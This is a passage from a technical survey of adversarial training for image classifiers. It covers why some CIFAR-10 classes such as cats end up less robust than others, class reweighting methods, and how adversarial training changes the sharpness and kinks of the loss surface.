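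Under this model, the accuracy loss could come from training and not from the data. A classifier with deep dimples in the right places can be both robust and accurate, as the separation argument requires, but gradient descent has to bend the boundary much more to reach it. Shamir and colleagues tested the model directly only where they knew the manifold exactly, on a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. In their experiments on natural images, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images.

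### Why the boundary lies where it does

Distance and curvature describe the boundary of a trained network but do not predict it. Robust accuracy at a budget of ε is the share of images that the network classifies correctly with a margin above ε, so explaining robustness by larger margins is circular. Curvature adds some information because a flatter boundary leaves an attacker fewer nearby directions to use, but it does not determine the margin, since two equally flat boundaries can lie at different distances from the same image.

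Only the linear theorem predicts the position of the boundary from the data and the perturbation budget. Nobody has proved a comparable result for the deep networks in these experiments. The best evidence for them is that changing the training images moves the boundary in the expected direction, but the size of the movement is unexplained.

The effect on individual classes is even harder to predict. Adversarial training raised the entropy of the wrong classes near cats from 1.56 to 1.97 in the ResNet-50 but lowered it from 1.53 to 1.41 in the WideResNet. The two adversarially trained networks had different sets of classes around the same cats.

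## Why some classes end up less robust than others

Adversarial training moves the decision boundary much farther from the images of some classes than from those of others. Class-wise robustness is robust accuracy measured separately for each class, and the disparity is the gap between the most and least robust classes. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each of its ten classes, so class imbalance cannot cause the disparity on that dataset.

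### The ten classes of CIFAR-10

*To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu et al., 2021) reports the per-class errors of two ResNet-18s, one trained naturally and the other adversarially with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. Robust error is the share of images that a network misclassifies under a 20-step PGD attack, including those it misclassifies without any attack. The last column of the table gives the share misclassified only under attack.

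| Class | Natural error, natural training | Natural error, adversarial training | Robust error, adversarial training | Correct until attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% | 34.4% |
| Truck | 4.3% | 9.5% | 42.3% | 32.8% |
| Airplane | 4.0% | 11.7% | 44.9% | 33.2% |
| Horse | 5.2% | 9.8% | 47.0% | 37.2% |
| Frog | 5.1% | 12.6% | 51.5% | 38.9% |
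| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% | 39.5% |
| Bird | 6.4% | 23.3% | 68.4% | 45.1% |
| Deer | 6.1% | 20.8% | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% | 47.9% |

The naturally trained network had 0% robust accuracy in every class. Adversarial training raised this to 65.7% for cars but only 17.3% for cats. Of that 48-point gap, 29 points come from cats having a higher error rate than cars without any attack, and 20 from cats being more often classified correctly until they are attacked. Deer are the class most vulnerable to the attack itself.

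Xu and colleagues call the disparity in natural accuracy negligible before adversarial training. The gap between cats and cars is small then in percentage points, at 9.5 compared with 28.7 afterwards. But the ratio of their errors hardly changes, with the cat error 6.3 times the car error after natural training and 5.7 times after adversarial training. Adversarial training roughly doubles or triples the natural error of most classes, so part of the wider gap may come from the network getting worse overall. Xu and colleagues raise this possibility and answer it with theory. Comparing the robust network with a naturally trained one of the same average accuracy would be a more direct test.

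### The same weak classes in other networks

Xu and colleagues found similar disparities in a WideResNet-28, on SVHN, with an $\ell_2$ attack, and with randomized smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether the weak classes depend on the network by comparing the pattern of accuracy across classes between pairs of naturally trained networks with different architectures. The cosine similarity was above 0.93 for every pair on CIFAR-10 and above 0.88 on ImageNet. When they changed the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or the weight decay, it was above 0.97. Five adversarially trained ImageNet networks had similarities above 0.92. The exception was MNIST, where two small networks had a similarity of 0.64, probably because each class has so few errors that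 chance affects the pattern.

Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) audited 17 robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench's $\ell_2$ leaderboard in *GF-Score*. Cats were the weakest class in 13 networks and dogs in the other four, while cars were the strongest in ten. These results agree with a 2021 analysis by Tian and colleagues, which they credit with showing that class-wise weaknesses are systematic. Their score is calculated without attacking the network. For each image, it is about 1.25 times the gap between the correct class's probability and the next highest, or zero if the network is wrong. They treat it as a lower bound on the size of the $\ell_2$ perturbation that changes the label.

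They also conclude that more robust networks have larger disparities, but this depends on how one measures the gap. Two of their networks have nearly the same robust accuracy, 73.66% and 72.91%, but the gaps between their best and worst classes are 0.11 and 0.43. Their average scores are 0.105 and 0.488, so the larger gap mostly reflects higher confidence. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that divides by the average, shows the opposite trend. Across the five ImageNet networks in the audit, it falls steadily from 0.454 to 0.299 as robust accuracy rises from 25.32% to 38.14%.

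### Two classes with different spreads

Xu and colleagues used a simple model to show why adversarial training might treat two equally common classes differently. Each input has d coordinates with Gaussian noise. In class −1, every coordinate has mean −η and standard deviation σ. In class +1, the mean is η and the standard deviation is Kσ, with K above 1, so class +1 is more spread out and harder to classify. The best linear classifier weights all the coordinates equally, and only its constant term remains to be chosen:

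$$b_{\text{nat}}=g(\eta)=\frac{K^2+1}{K^2-1}\,d\eta-K\sqrt{\frac{4d^2\eta^2}{(K^2-1)^2}+\frac{2\ln K}{K^2-1}\,d\sigma^2}$$

An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with a budget ε below η moves every coordinate by ε towards the other class. The means become ±(η − ε) and the spreads stay the same, so the robust classifier's constant term is g(η − ε). Because g is increasing, this term is smaller than the natural classifier's g(η), so the robust classifier labels more inputs −1.

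With one coordinate and η = 2, σ = 1, K = 2 and ε = 1, the natural boundary lies at −0.34 and misclassifies 4.8% of the compact class and 12.1% of the spread-out class. The robust boundary lies at 0.24, where the natural errors are 1.3% and 18.9%. Under attack, the natural boundary happens to give almost equal errors, 25.5% and 25.1%, while the robust boundary gives 10.8% and 35.2%. The average robust error falls by only 2.3 points, while the gap between the classes grows to 24 points. The average falls because the compact class is denser near the boundary, so each step towards the spread-out class corrects more examples than it misclassifies.

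In this model, adversarial training lowers the compact class's natural error, but on CIFAR-10 it raised the natural error of every class. To account for that, Xu and colleagues add many weak coordinates whose means are smaller than ε, which a robust classifier has to ignore. Both natural errors then rise, and the spread-out class's error rises more. But they set the spreads by hand and did not measure whether photographs of cats are more spread out than photographs of cars, so the model shows only one way a disparity could arise.

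### Unequal class sizes

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, gave both classes the same spread but made one R times as common as the other. They separate the loss of natural accuracy into a cost to both classes and an extra cost to the rare one. Their worked example has m strong coordinates with means ±η and n weak ones with means ±γ, where γ < ε < η, and noise of standard deviation 1. The natural errors of the best natural and the best robust classifier are

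$$\Phi\!\Big(-S\pm\frac{\ln R}{2S}\Big)\quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\!\Big(-\sqrt{m}\,\eta\pm\frac{\ln R}{2\sqrt{m}\,(\eta-\epsilon)}\Big),\qquad S=\sqrt{m\eta^2+n\gamma^2}$$

Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value, and the plus sign applies to the rare class.

Suppose there are 4 strong coordinates with η = 1 and 48 weak ones with γ = 0.5, and the budget is 0.75. If the classes are equally common, the natural classifier misclassifies 0.003% of each class and the robust classifier 2.3%. The robust classifier does worse because it ignores the weak coordinates, which Hu and colleagues describe as a change in the classifier's direction. If one class is about 7.4 times as common as the other, the natural classifier still misclassifies less than 0.01% of each class, but the robust classifier misclassifies half of the rare class and 0.003% of the common one.

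The rare class loses extra accuracy because a classifier that minimises average error favours the common class, more so when the classes are harder to separate. The attack brings the class means closer together, which increases the ln R term from 0.25 to 2. Hu and colleagues prove that both effects occur for Gaussian classes with any means, any shared covariance and any $\ell_p$ attack. They also report a flaw in a 2022 proof by Ma and colleagues, who measured disparity by the variance of robust error between classes.

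Heavy-tailed data behave differently from Gaussian data. In a Cauchy distribution, extreme values are far more common, and a value far from both class centres is almost equally likely under either class. Let D be the largest difference between the class means in any coordinate. If R is at least 2 + 4D², the natural and the robust classifier both give every input the common label, so adversarial training cannot widen the disparity. If D is large enough relative to R, adversarial training reduces the disparity. When the classes are equally common, robustness still lowers natural accuracy for most heavy-tailed distributions, but not for Cauchy data under an $\ell_\infty$ attack.

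Hu and colleagues tested the theory on pairs of classes with R up to 10. When class sizes were unequal, adversarial training increased the disparity in natural accuracy on synthetic Gaussian data, MNIST and CIFAR-10. The increase grew with R on the Gaussian data and MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 (cats against dogs) it shrank almost to zero at R = 5 and R = 10, where the naturally trained network already misclassified nearly all the rare images. They also found that CIFAR-10's images are more scattered than MNIST's, which fits the heavy-tailed case. Class imbalance cannot explain the disparities in the table of ten CIFAR-10 classes, though, because those classes are the same size. With equal sizes and equal spreads, the Gaussian theory predicts no disparity.

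### Whether difficulty explains the disparity

Cats may be less robust because they are harder to recognise. A class's error after natural training is a better measure of this difficulty than its error after adversarial training, which is part of the result to be explained. In Xu and colleagues' figures, classes with higher error after natural training tend to have higher robust error. The rank correlation across classes is 0.93 for the ResNet-18, 0.85 for the WideResNet-28, and about 0.78 for the ten digits of SVHN.

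Natural error predicts the size of the differences much less well. Deer and horses have nearly the same error after natural training, 6.1% and 5.2%, but their robust errors after adversarial training are 74.7% and 47.0%. The WideResNet has a similar gap. On SVHN, the digits 0 and 6 both have a natural error of 3.6%, but robust errors of 47.2% and 62.6%. A naturally trained network might recognise deer mostly by weak evidence that an attacker can cancel. Its natural error would not reveal this, because the evidence works well on unperturbed images.

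Benz and colleagues suggest that the weak classes are difficult because they resemble another class. In their experiments, cats and dogs were often mistaken for each other, at similar rates in both directions, and most confusions on CIFAR-100 fell within groups of related classes, such as the different kinds of people. This is limited evidence, since a table of confusions only records the network's errors. The same classes are weak across architectures and optimisers, which is stronger evidence that the cause lies in the images.

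Benz and colleagues also trained some networks on images built to contain mainly robust features (patterns that still predict the label under attack) and others on images built to contain mainly non-robust features. Accuracy varied between classes in both cases, so the disparity doesn't seem to require one particular kind of feature.

Still, which class is weakest depends on the type of perturbation. When Benz and colleagues tested a ResNet-56 with 93.7% natural accuracy, cats were the weakest class under adversarial perturbations, but dogs were the weakest under most natural corruptions, such as frost and pixelation. A single difficulty value per class cannot describe both results.

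### Features that classes share

Wei and colleagues argue that cross-class features, which similar classes share, help even if those classes are easy to confuse. For example, wheels don't distinguish cars from trucks, but they do separate both from the eight other classes.

To measure how much a network uses such features, they look at its last layer, which computes the score of class i as a weighted sum of n features $g(x)_j$ with weights $W_{ij}$. The attribution vector lists the terms of that sum:

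$$A_i(x)=\big(g(x)_1W_{i1},\,\dots,\,g(x)_nW_{in}\big)$$

They average this vector over adversarially perturbed test images of class i, then compute the cosine similarity $C_{ij}$ between the averages of each two classes. The class attribution similarity score adds up the positive similarities:

$$\mathrm{CAS}=\sum_{i\neq j}\max(C_{ij},0)$$

With ten classes, the sum has 90 terms, so the score can range from 0 to 90. Wei and colleagues tracked the score in the ResNet whose test robustness peaked at epoch 108 of 200, and in networks trained with larger budgets.

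| Training budget | CAS: epoch 10 / best epoch / last epoch | Robust accuracy: epoch 10 / best epoch / last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 / 25.6 / 9.0 | 36.9% / 47.8% / 42.5% |
| 12/255 | 15.6 / 18.9 / 8.7 | 29.8% / 38.7% / 34.1% |
| 16/255 | 14.4 / 17.5 / 8.4 | 23.8% / 31.3% / 28.1% |

At a perturbation size of 8/255, the average similarity between two classes rose from 0.19 to 0.28 and then fell to 0.10. At 2/255, where robust overfitting is mild, the networks from the best and last epochs differed little. The score also fell between the best and last epochs on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with $\ell_2$ training and in a vision transformer. When FGSM training collapsed through catastrophic overfitting, the score dropped to 2.1.

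Wei and colleagues use this to explain robust overfitting. Early in training, both shared and class-specific features lower the robust loss. Once the loss is low, shared features keep it from falling further, because wheels in a picture of a car also raise the truck score, and ordinary labels penalise any probability given to trucks. The network then lowers its training loss by relying on features of a single class and memorising training images, which leaves it with less evidence for classifying new images. In one example, the best checkpoint attended to a whole car including its wheels, while the last checkpoint attended only to the roof and misclassified the car under attack.

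Soft labels spread some probability over other classes, so the network can keep using shared features without a penalty. In knowledge distillation, these labels come from the output of another trained network. Adversarial training with distillation also reduces robust overfitting, and Wei and colleagues found no large difference in the score between its best and last epochs.

They support the argument with a model of three classes. Each class has one feature of its own, and each pair of classes shares one. Every feature has mean μ and standard deviation σ in the classes that have it and is zero elsewhere. The network gives weight $w_1$ to a class's own feature and $w_2$ to its two shared ones. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget ε and a penalty λ on large weights, the average robust loss is

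$$-(\mu-2\epsilon)\,w_1-\Big(\mu-2\epsilon-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\Big)w_2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,(w_1^2+w_2^2)$$

The extra σ/√π appears because the loss compares the correct class with the highest-scoring wrong class. Each of the image's two shared features also raises the score of one wrong class. The larger of the two cancels, leaving the smaller one, which has mean μ − σ/√π.

The best $w_2$ is therefore zero whenever ε exceeds (μ − σ/√π)/2, while $w_1$ stays positive up to ε = μ/2. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the network drops the shared features once ε exceeds 0.36 but keeps its class-specific ones up to 0.5. Softening the labels by 10% raises the threshold for the shared features to 0.41. Dropping the shared features hurts accuracy, because the correct class's lead over any one other class is the sum of two independent noisy terms, and weighting them equally makes that lead 41% larger relative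 to its noise than using the class-specific feature alone.

The model explains why shared features are fragile, but not why their use rises and then falls, because gradient descent on this loss from zero weights moves $w_2$ steadily to its final value. The model also assumes unlimited data, so it has no gap between training and test images. The explanation for the rise and fall therefore depends on the measurements, which show only a correlation. A network that memorises its training images may also develop more distinct attribution vectors for each class, in which case a falling score would accompany overfitting without causing it. The score also cannot be the only influence on robustness, because the last network at 8/255 has a lower score than the network at epoch 10 but is more robust.

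The three classes in the model are interchangeable, so it does not explain why cats are less robust than cars. One possible explanation is that cats and dogs share many features that distinguish them from vehicles, but few features that distinguish cats from dogs survive an attack. Measuring whether such pairs account for most of the robust accuracy lost after the best epoch would test this.

### Reweighting and larger budgets for weak classes

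Xu and colleagues tried to reduce the disparity with a method called Fair Robust Learning. It starts from an adversarially trained network and repeatedly measures each class's natural error and boundary error (the "correct until attacked" column in the CIFAR-10 table) on held-out images. If either error exceeds the average by more than a set tolerance, the method raises its weight in the loss for that class. An alternative version responds to a high boundary error by giving the class a larger perturbation budget during training, up to 16/255.

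The next table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a tolerance of 5 points.

| Training method | Natural error: average / worst class | Robust error: average / worst class |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 15.5% / 33.8% | 56.4% / 82.7% |
| TRADES, penalty weight 6 | 19.6% / 39.1% | 49.3% / 77.6% |
| Fair Robust Learning, reweighting | 16.0% / 22.5% | 57.6% / 73.3% |
| Fair Robust Learning, larger budgets | 16.9% / 24.9% | 51.9% / 75.5% |
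| Fair Robust Learning, both | 17.0% / 26.8% | 52.7% / 69.5% |

Reweighting reduces the worst-class natural error the most but barely lowers the worst-class boundary error. To find out why, Xu and colleagues raised only the weight of the deer class's boundary error, by up to 4.5 times. The boundary error fell, but the natural error rose, so much of the improvement came from turning boundary errors into natural errors. Raising the perturbation budget for deer by up to 2.5 times reduced the boundary error without increasing the natural error.

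Combining both changes cut the worst class's robust error by 13 points compared with adversarial training, but lowered average natural accuracy by 1.5 points. TRADES is a harder baseline. In a WideResNet-28, its average natural error was 15.5%, nearly the same as the combined method's 15.4%. Compared with TRADES, the combined method lowered the worst class's robust error from 71.8% to 67.1% but raised the average robust error from 47.3% to 53.2%. On SVHN, the combined method lowered average robust error from 46.4% under adversarial training to 43.9%, and the worst class's from 73.7% to 64.0%. All these robust errors were measured with PGD attacks, and a stronger attack might raise them.

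Benz and colleagues used a simpler rule. After each epoch, they raised a class's weight by 0.05 if its accuracy was below average and lowered it by 0.05 if it was above. In adversarial training, this reduced the gap between the weakest class and the average robust accuracy from more than 30 points to about 15. The robust accuracy of cats rose by about 7 points, but the average fell from 48.8% to 40.2%, so most of the narrowing came from making other classes worse. In natural training, giving cats a weight of 100 raised their accuracy from 83.7% to 97.0% but lowered overall accuracy from 92.9% to 60.9%.

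Newer methods still adjust training class by class. Among those Shah and colleagues list, Zhi and colleagues (2025) optimise the weight of each class in adversarial training, and Jin and colleagues (2025) penalise a measure of how strongly the network confuses classes under attack. General improvements in robust training also seem to narrow the relative gap between classes. In the audit by Shah and colleagues, a network with 69.24% robust accuracy scored about six times as high on cars as on cats (0.232 and 0.038), while the most robust network, with 82.32%, scored about twice as high (0.616 and 0.283).

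## How the loss changes with the weights: sharpness during adversarial training

Reweighting classes or enlarging their perturbation budgets changes what a network learns, but the network still learns by gradient descent on its weights. Adversarial training also changes the loss surface on which that descent takes place.

### Two loss surfaces

Natural training minimizes the natural loss, and adversarial training minimizes the robust loss. The two losses form different surfaces over the same weights, and "sharpness" can refer to either surface. Comparisons of the two kinds of training usually involve different networks measured on different surfaces.

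Most researchers, including Feng and Paudice, hold the adversarial examples fixed when they measure the sharpness of the robust loss, to save computation. This gives the right gradient, but the measured sharpness is only a lower bound on the sharpness of the robust loss. The robust loss equals the loss on the fixed examples at the current weights and is at least as high at all other weights. If both losses are smooth, they therefore have the same slope at the current weights, and the robust loss curves upwards at least as much.

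How much curvature the shortcut misses depends on the norm. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the worst image often lies at a corner of the box the attacker may search, and it stays there when the weights change slightly. The two curvatures then agree until the worst image moves to a different corner. With an $\ell_2$ budget, the worst image moves along a sphere as the weights change, so the robust loss has extra curvature everywhere.

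### Where the gradient jumps

When the worst image moves suddenly, the gradient of the robust loss can jump. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, proved a limit on the size of the jump. They assume that the gradient of the ordinary loss with respect to the weights changes at a rate of at most A as the weights move, and at most B as the image moves. The gradient of the robust loss $\mathcal{L}_\epsilon$ then satisfies

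$$\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_\epsilon(\theta_1)-\nabla\mathcal{L}_\epsilon(\theta_2)\|\ \le\ A\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+2\epsilon B$$

The proof bounds the effects of changing the weights and changing the image separately. Moving the weights from θ₁ to θ₂ with the image held fixed changes the gradient by at most A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. The worst images for the two sets of weights both lie within ε of the original, so they are at most 2ε apart, and swapping them changes the gradient by at most 2εB. As θ₂ approaches θ₁, the first bound shrinks to zero but the second stays at 2εB. The robust loss is still continuous, although its gradient can jump.

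Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has one weight and one training input, x = 1, and the loss ln(1 + exp(θx)). Natural training lowers this loss by making θ ever more negative. The attacker can move the input anywhere between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If θ is positive, the worst choice is 1 + ε, and if θ is negative, it is 1 − ε. Just to the left and right of θ = 0, the robust loss therefore has slopes of

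$$\frac{1-\epsilon}{2}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1+\epsilon}{2}$$

With no attacker, the loss has slope 0.5 on both sides of θ = 0. At ε = 0.6 the left and right slopes are 0.2 and 0.8, so the surface has a kink but still falls towards negative θ, and training can make progress. At ε = 1.2 they are −0.1 and 1.1, so the loss rises in both directions and the best model has θ = 0, which gives every input the same output. In each case the slopes differ by ε, the largest jump the theorem allows, because B is 1/2 at θ = 0.

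Once the attacker can move the input past zero, where the label should change, the best model gives the same output for every input. Liu and colleagues prove a similar result for linear classifiers with any number of classes K. Their formula for the critical budget depends on the weights and grows without limit as the weights shrink, but a simpler argument gives a fixed value. If the budget is large enough to set every pixel to zero, every linear classifier without constant terms gives all classes equal scores on the resulting image, so its loss under attack is at least ln K. Zero weights achieve this minimum, so they are optimal.

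With two classes, far smaller budgets can have this effect. Near zero weights, the worst-case logistic loss changes in direction w by half of $\epsilon\|w\|_1-m^\top w$, where m is the average of each image multiplied by its label, +1 or −1. This change is never negative once ε reaches the largest absolute coordinate of m. If the classes are the same size, that coordinate is half the largest difference between the two average images in any one colour value. There is no such formula for deep networks, but popular initialisation schemes start their weights close to zero.

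### Training on a surface with kinks

On a smooth surface, gradients shrink as the weights approach a minimum, so the steps shrink too. At a kink, they may not. In the example with ε = 1.2 and a step size of 0.1, a weight just to the right of zero moves left by 0.11 and then needs about eleven steps of 0.01 to return. It never settles at the best value, which is zero.

Liu and colleagues derive a general version for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a random batch of images. After enough steps, for any γ of at least 2,

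$$P\big(\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_\epsilon(\theta_t)\|>\gamma\,\epsilon B\big)\ <\ \frac{4}{\gamma^2-2\gamma+4}$$

The right side is 1 at γ = 2, 1/3 at γ = 4 and about 0.05 at γ = 10. Without an attacker, ε is zero and the gradient vanishes in the long run. Gradients of order εB could persist under attack, but the theorem gives only an upper bound, so it does not prove that they do.

Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with different adversarial budgets and recorded the gradient norm in the first and last 2,000 updates. Early in training, larger budgets gave smaller gradients, the weights moved away from their starting point more slowly, and robust training error fell more slowly. Late in training, larger budgets instead gave larger gradients, and the gradient was almost zero in the naturally trained network.

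The early result resembles the linear case, in which a large perturbation budget makes it hard to leave the region around zero weights. Kinks in the loss surface are one possible explanation for the late result. Another is that the network cannot fit all its adversarial examples, which would keep its batch gradients sizeable even on a smooth surface. A naturally trained network fits almost every training image, so its batch gradients are near zero.

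Liu and colleagues also estimated the 20 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian with respect to the weights. These eigenvalues grew consistently with the budget, even after division by the average loss at random weights to correct for differences in the loss's overall scale. However, the estimates hold the adversarial examples fixed, so they leave out the jumps that the theory describes.

In a second, more direct test of the connection, the researchers shifted the trained weights by equal amounts in opposite directions and compared the adversarial perturbations at the two ends. Along a random direction, the perturbations remained very similar and robust error did not change. Along the direction of greatest curvature, robust error rose sharply and the perturbations became much less alike. The theory predicts this link between curvature and changing perturbations, but a shift that strongly alters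 the network's predictions would change its adversarial examples with or without kinks.

If large budgets mainly hinder the start of training, raising the budget gradually should help. Liu and colleagues increased the budget ε from zero to its target during training. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the linear schedule lowered robust error from 57.26% to 55.69% under a strong 100-step attack and left natural error at about 18.6%. For a VGG network, an older convolutional design, natural error fell from 28.25% to 23.56%, but robust error barely changed. On MNIST, the schedules gave good results over a wider range of learning rates than a constant budget did. The MNIST robust errors are less reliable. With a constant budget, an attack that uses no gradients produced 19.58% error, while gradient-based attacks produced at most 15.18%, which is a sign of gradient masking.

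Small networks can also get stuck when their ReLU units always output zero. Adversarial training favours such units because no perturbation can affect them. If every unit in a layer outputs zero for every training image, the layers before it receive no gradient and the layers after it produce a constant output. Liu and colleagues found that this usually happens when the network is narrow and the perturbation budget is large.

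Kinks can disrupt training even in a linear classifier, where the worst-case loss contains the $\ell_1$ norm of the weights and so has a kink wherever a weight crosses zero. Feng and Paudice use these kinks to build the data set mentioned in the section on decision boundaries, on which the loss stays high for any chosen number of steps T and rises infinitely often. It contains a single example, with one coordinate equal to 2 and 16T⁴ others equal to 1/(4T²). The small coordinates are below the budget c, so their best weights are zero, but gradient descent keeps overshooting. While the loss is high, a step lowers a slightly positive weight by nearly c times the step size, making it negative, and the next step raises it again. Each error is tiny, but at large step sizes the errors together raise the loss by more than the useful coordinate lowers it. At T = 100 the example has 1.6 billion small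 coordinates, so this is a worst case and not a model of photographs.

### Curvature from the attack itself

The kinks do not explain why a network trained with a larger budget would end up in a more curved region. In *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021) tried to prove that a larger budget has this effect on a linear classifier when the budget is measured in the $\ell_2$ norm.

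The full Hessian for one image has a simple form. Let x′ be the image after the worst-case attack, p the probability of the correct label at x′, and ŵ the weights divided by their length:

$$p(1-p)\,x'x'^\top\ +\ (1-p)\,\frac{\epsilon}{\|w\|}\,\big(I-\hat w\hat w^\top\big)$$

The first term is the curvature with the adversarial example held fixed. The second arises because the attack always points against the weight vector w, so rotating w also rotates the attack. This second term grows with the attack budget and is the same in every direction perpendicular to w.

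Yamada and colleagues evaluate this Hessian at weights where the gradient is zero for each training image individually. Its nonzero eigenvalues there equal ε/(2‖w‖). Longer weights would make the same classifier look flatter, so they fix the length of the weights and conclude that sharpness grows with the perturbation budget ε.

The theorem's condition is very restrictive, because the gradient for an image is zero only if the image, multiplied by its label, points along w and has length exactly ε. The attack then moves the image to zero, where p = 1/2 and the classifier favors neither class. Because the length must equal ε, the same image cannot satisfy the condition at two different budgets, yet the theorem compares budgets. When the condition holds, the first term of the Hessian is zero, so the entire result comes from curvature that the fixed-example measure leaves out.

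Outside this special case the extra term is still present, but for ordinary images it is probably small next to the largest eigenvalue. With p = 0.9, ε = 0.5, weights of length 2 and an attacked image of length 10, the first term has an eigenvalue of 9 and the second has eigenvalues of 0.025. In the linear model, the attack therefore affects curvature mainly by changing the model's confidence. If it lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.9, the factor p(1 − p) rises from 0.0099 to 0.09. Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for data that a linear classifier can separate under attack. They show that, at the same weights, a larger attack budget gives more curvature in every direction.

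Yamada and colleagues also show that random noise sharpens the loss much less than adversarial noise. With uniform random noise, the eigenvalues go to zero as the loss approaches its minimum. Confidence also affects this comparison, because the classifier trained on random noise becomes certain, while the adversarially trained one, under their condition, is at p = 1/2.

Their experiments are better evidence than the theorem. They plotted the loss along random weight directions for a linear classifier on two MNIST classes and for a ResNet-18, scaling each direction to the size of the network's weights. The scaling matters because doubling the weights of one ReLU layer and halving those of the next changes the sharpness without changing any output. They define the curve by repeating the attack at each point, so it also includes changes in the adversarial examples. In both models, larger training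 budgets gave sharper curves.

### Late in training

These results compare finished networks. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, follow the eigenvalues from epoch to epoch and use them to explain robust overfitting. They model the weights during SGD as a random cloud around an average position. If the loss is close to quadratic within the cloud and the average position is a minimum, the average loss over the cloud is the loss at its centre plus

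$$\tfrac12\,\mathrm{Tr}(H\Sigma)=\tfrac12\sum_i\lambda_i s_i^2$$

where H is the Hessian, Σ the covariance of the weights, $\lambda_i$ the eigenvalues of H and $s_i^2$ the variance of the weights along the corresponding direction. An eigenvalue of 50 with a variance of 0.001 adds 0.025 to the loss. Sharp directions therefore hurt only to the extent that the weights fluctuate along them.

Researchers usually cut the learning rate sharply partway through adversarial training, and test robustness tends to jump and then decline. In Xu and Zhang's account, the smaller steps shrink the cloud along the sharp directions, which lowers the sum and helps robust accuracy at first. But the eigenvalues keep growing as training continues, and their growth eventually outweighs the effect of the smaller cloud. Xu and Zhang, like Liu and colleagues, estimate these quantities with the adversarial examples held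 fixed.

Adversarial weight perturbation trains against small worst-case changes in the weights as well as in the images. It reduces the largest eigenvalues and the robust generalisation gap. But Xu and Zhang argue that it may penalise the eigenvalues too heavily, which makes the training loss harder to reduce, so they do not conclude that training should remove as much curvature as possible.

### The edge of stability

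Feng and Paudice found the opposite trend late in training. Their comparison uses a threshold that depends on the step size η. Suppose the loss along some direction is a parabola with second derivative λ. A gradient step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.01 and λ = 150, the factor is −0.5, so the weight overshoots the minimum but ends up closer to it. With λ = 250, the factor is −1.5, so each step moves the weight further away. The threshold between these two cases is λ = 2/η, which is 200 here.

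In 2021 Cohen and colleagues found that during natural training on the full data set, sharpness tends to rise steadily until it reaches the threshold 2/η and then oscillate around it, a pattern known as the edge of stability.

Feng and Paudice repeated the experiment with adversarial training, using the same architectures and implementation. They trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images from four classes and computed every step from all 1,000 images, which removes the randomness of batches. The networks were a fully connected network, a convolutional network, a ResNet and a vision transformer, each with 293,000 to 854,000 weights. They used mean squared error as the loss and FGSM as the attack, with $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 2/255, 3/255 and 4/255.

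Sharpness again rose at first, then oscillated around a falling trend and ended far below 2/η. The oscillations varied between architectures and step sizes, and the downward trend also appeared with $\ell_2$ attacks. Natural training showed the usual pattern in all settings except the fully connected network at a step size of 0.005.

One possible cause is that adversarial training changes its training images at every step. When Feng and Paudice instead added small random perturbations to the images at every step, the sharpness of a convolutional network behaved as in natural training. This rules out changing the images as a cause by itself, but the control is weak because random noise affects a network far less than an attack of the same size.

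Low sharpness on fixed examples does not stabilize adversarial training the way it stabilizes natural training. On a smooth loss, gradient descent is guaranteed to reduce the loss as long as sharpness stays below 2/η. In adversarial training, this guarantee covers only the examples from the current step. After the weights change, the attacker can choose new examples with higher loss. This may be why sharpness keeps oscillating so far below the threshold.

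### A model with two weights

To explain the fall in sharpness, Feng and Paudice adapted a model that Ahn and colleagues used in 2023 to study the edge of stability. The network has two weights, x and y, and outputs y(x + z) for input z. Its only training example has input 0 and target 0. The loss is the Huber loss, which for an error s is s²/2 when |s| ≤ 1 and |s| − 1/2 otherwise.

Without an attacker, the output is xy, so every point with x = 0 or y = 0 is a minimum. The sharpness at a point (0, y) is y². Training starts with weights large enough that the sharpness is above the stability threshold, 2/η. While y² is above this threshold, x oscillates instead of settling at zero, which slowly reduces y. Once y² falls just below 2/η, x converges to zero. The gradient with respect to y is then also zero, so y stops changing and the sharpness stays close to the threshold.

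An attacker who can change the input by up to c raises the size of the output to (|x| + c)|y|. Near the minimum, the robust loss is

$$\tfrac12\,(|x|+c)^2\,y^2$$

A point with x = 0 is no longer a minimum unless y is also zero, because the attacker can still produce an error of c|y|. Each step multiplies y by 1 − η(|x| + c)², so y shrinks towards zero. The only remaining minima are the points (x, 0), whose sharpness is (|x| + c)². Feng and Paudice prove that x ends up no larger than a constant times √η, so the limiting sharpness is of order η + c², compared with nearly 2/η in natural training.

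With η = 0.01 and c = 0.1, the threshold 2/η is 200, while η + c² is 0.02. Near x = 0, each step shrinks y by about one part in 10,000, so y takes roughly 20,000 steps to fall from 5 to 0.5, which lowers the sharpness from about 25 to about 0.3. This resembles the slow decline in the experiments.

The model also contains the kink that Liu and colleagues described. At x = 0, the slope in the x direction jumps from −cy² to cy². The size of this jump, 2cy², equals the limit 2εB with ε = c and B = y². The kink keeps x from settling at zero while y is large, but it disappears as y goes to zero.

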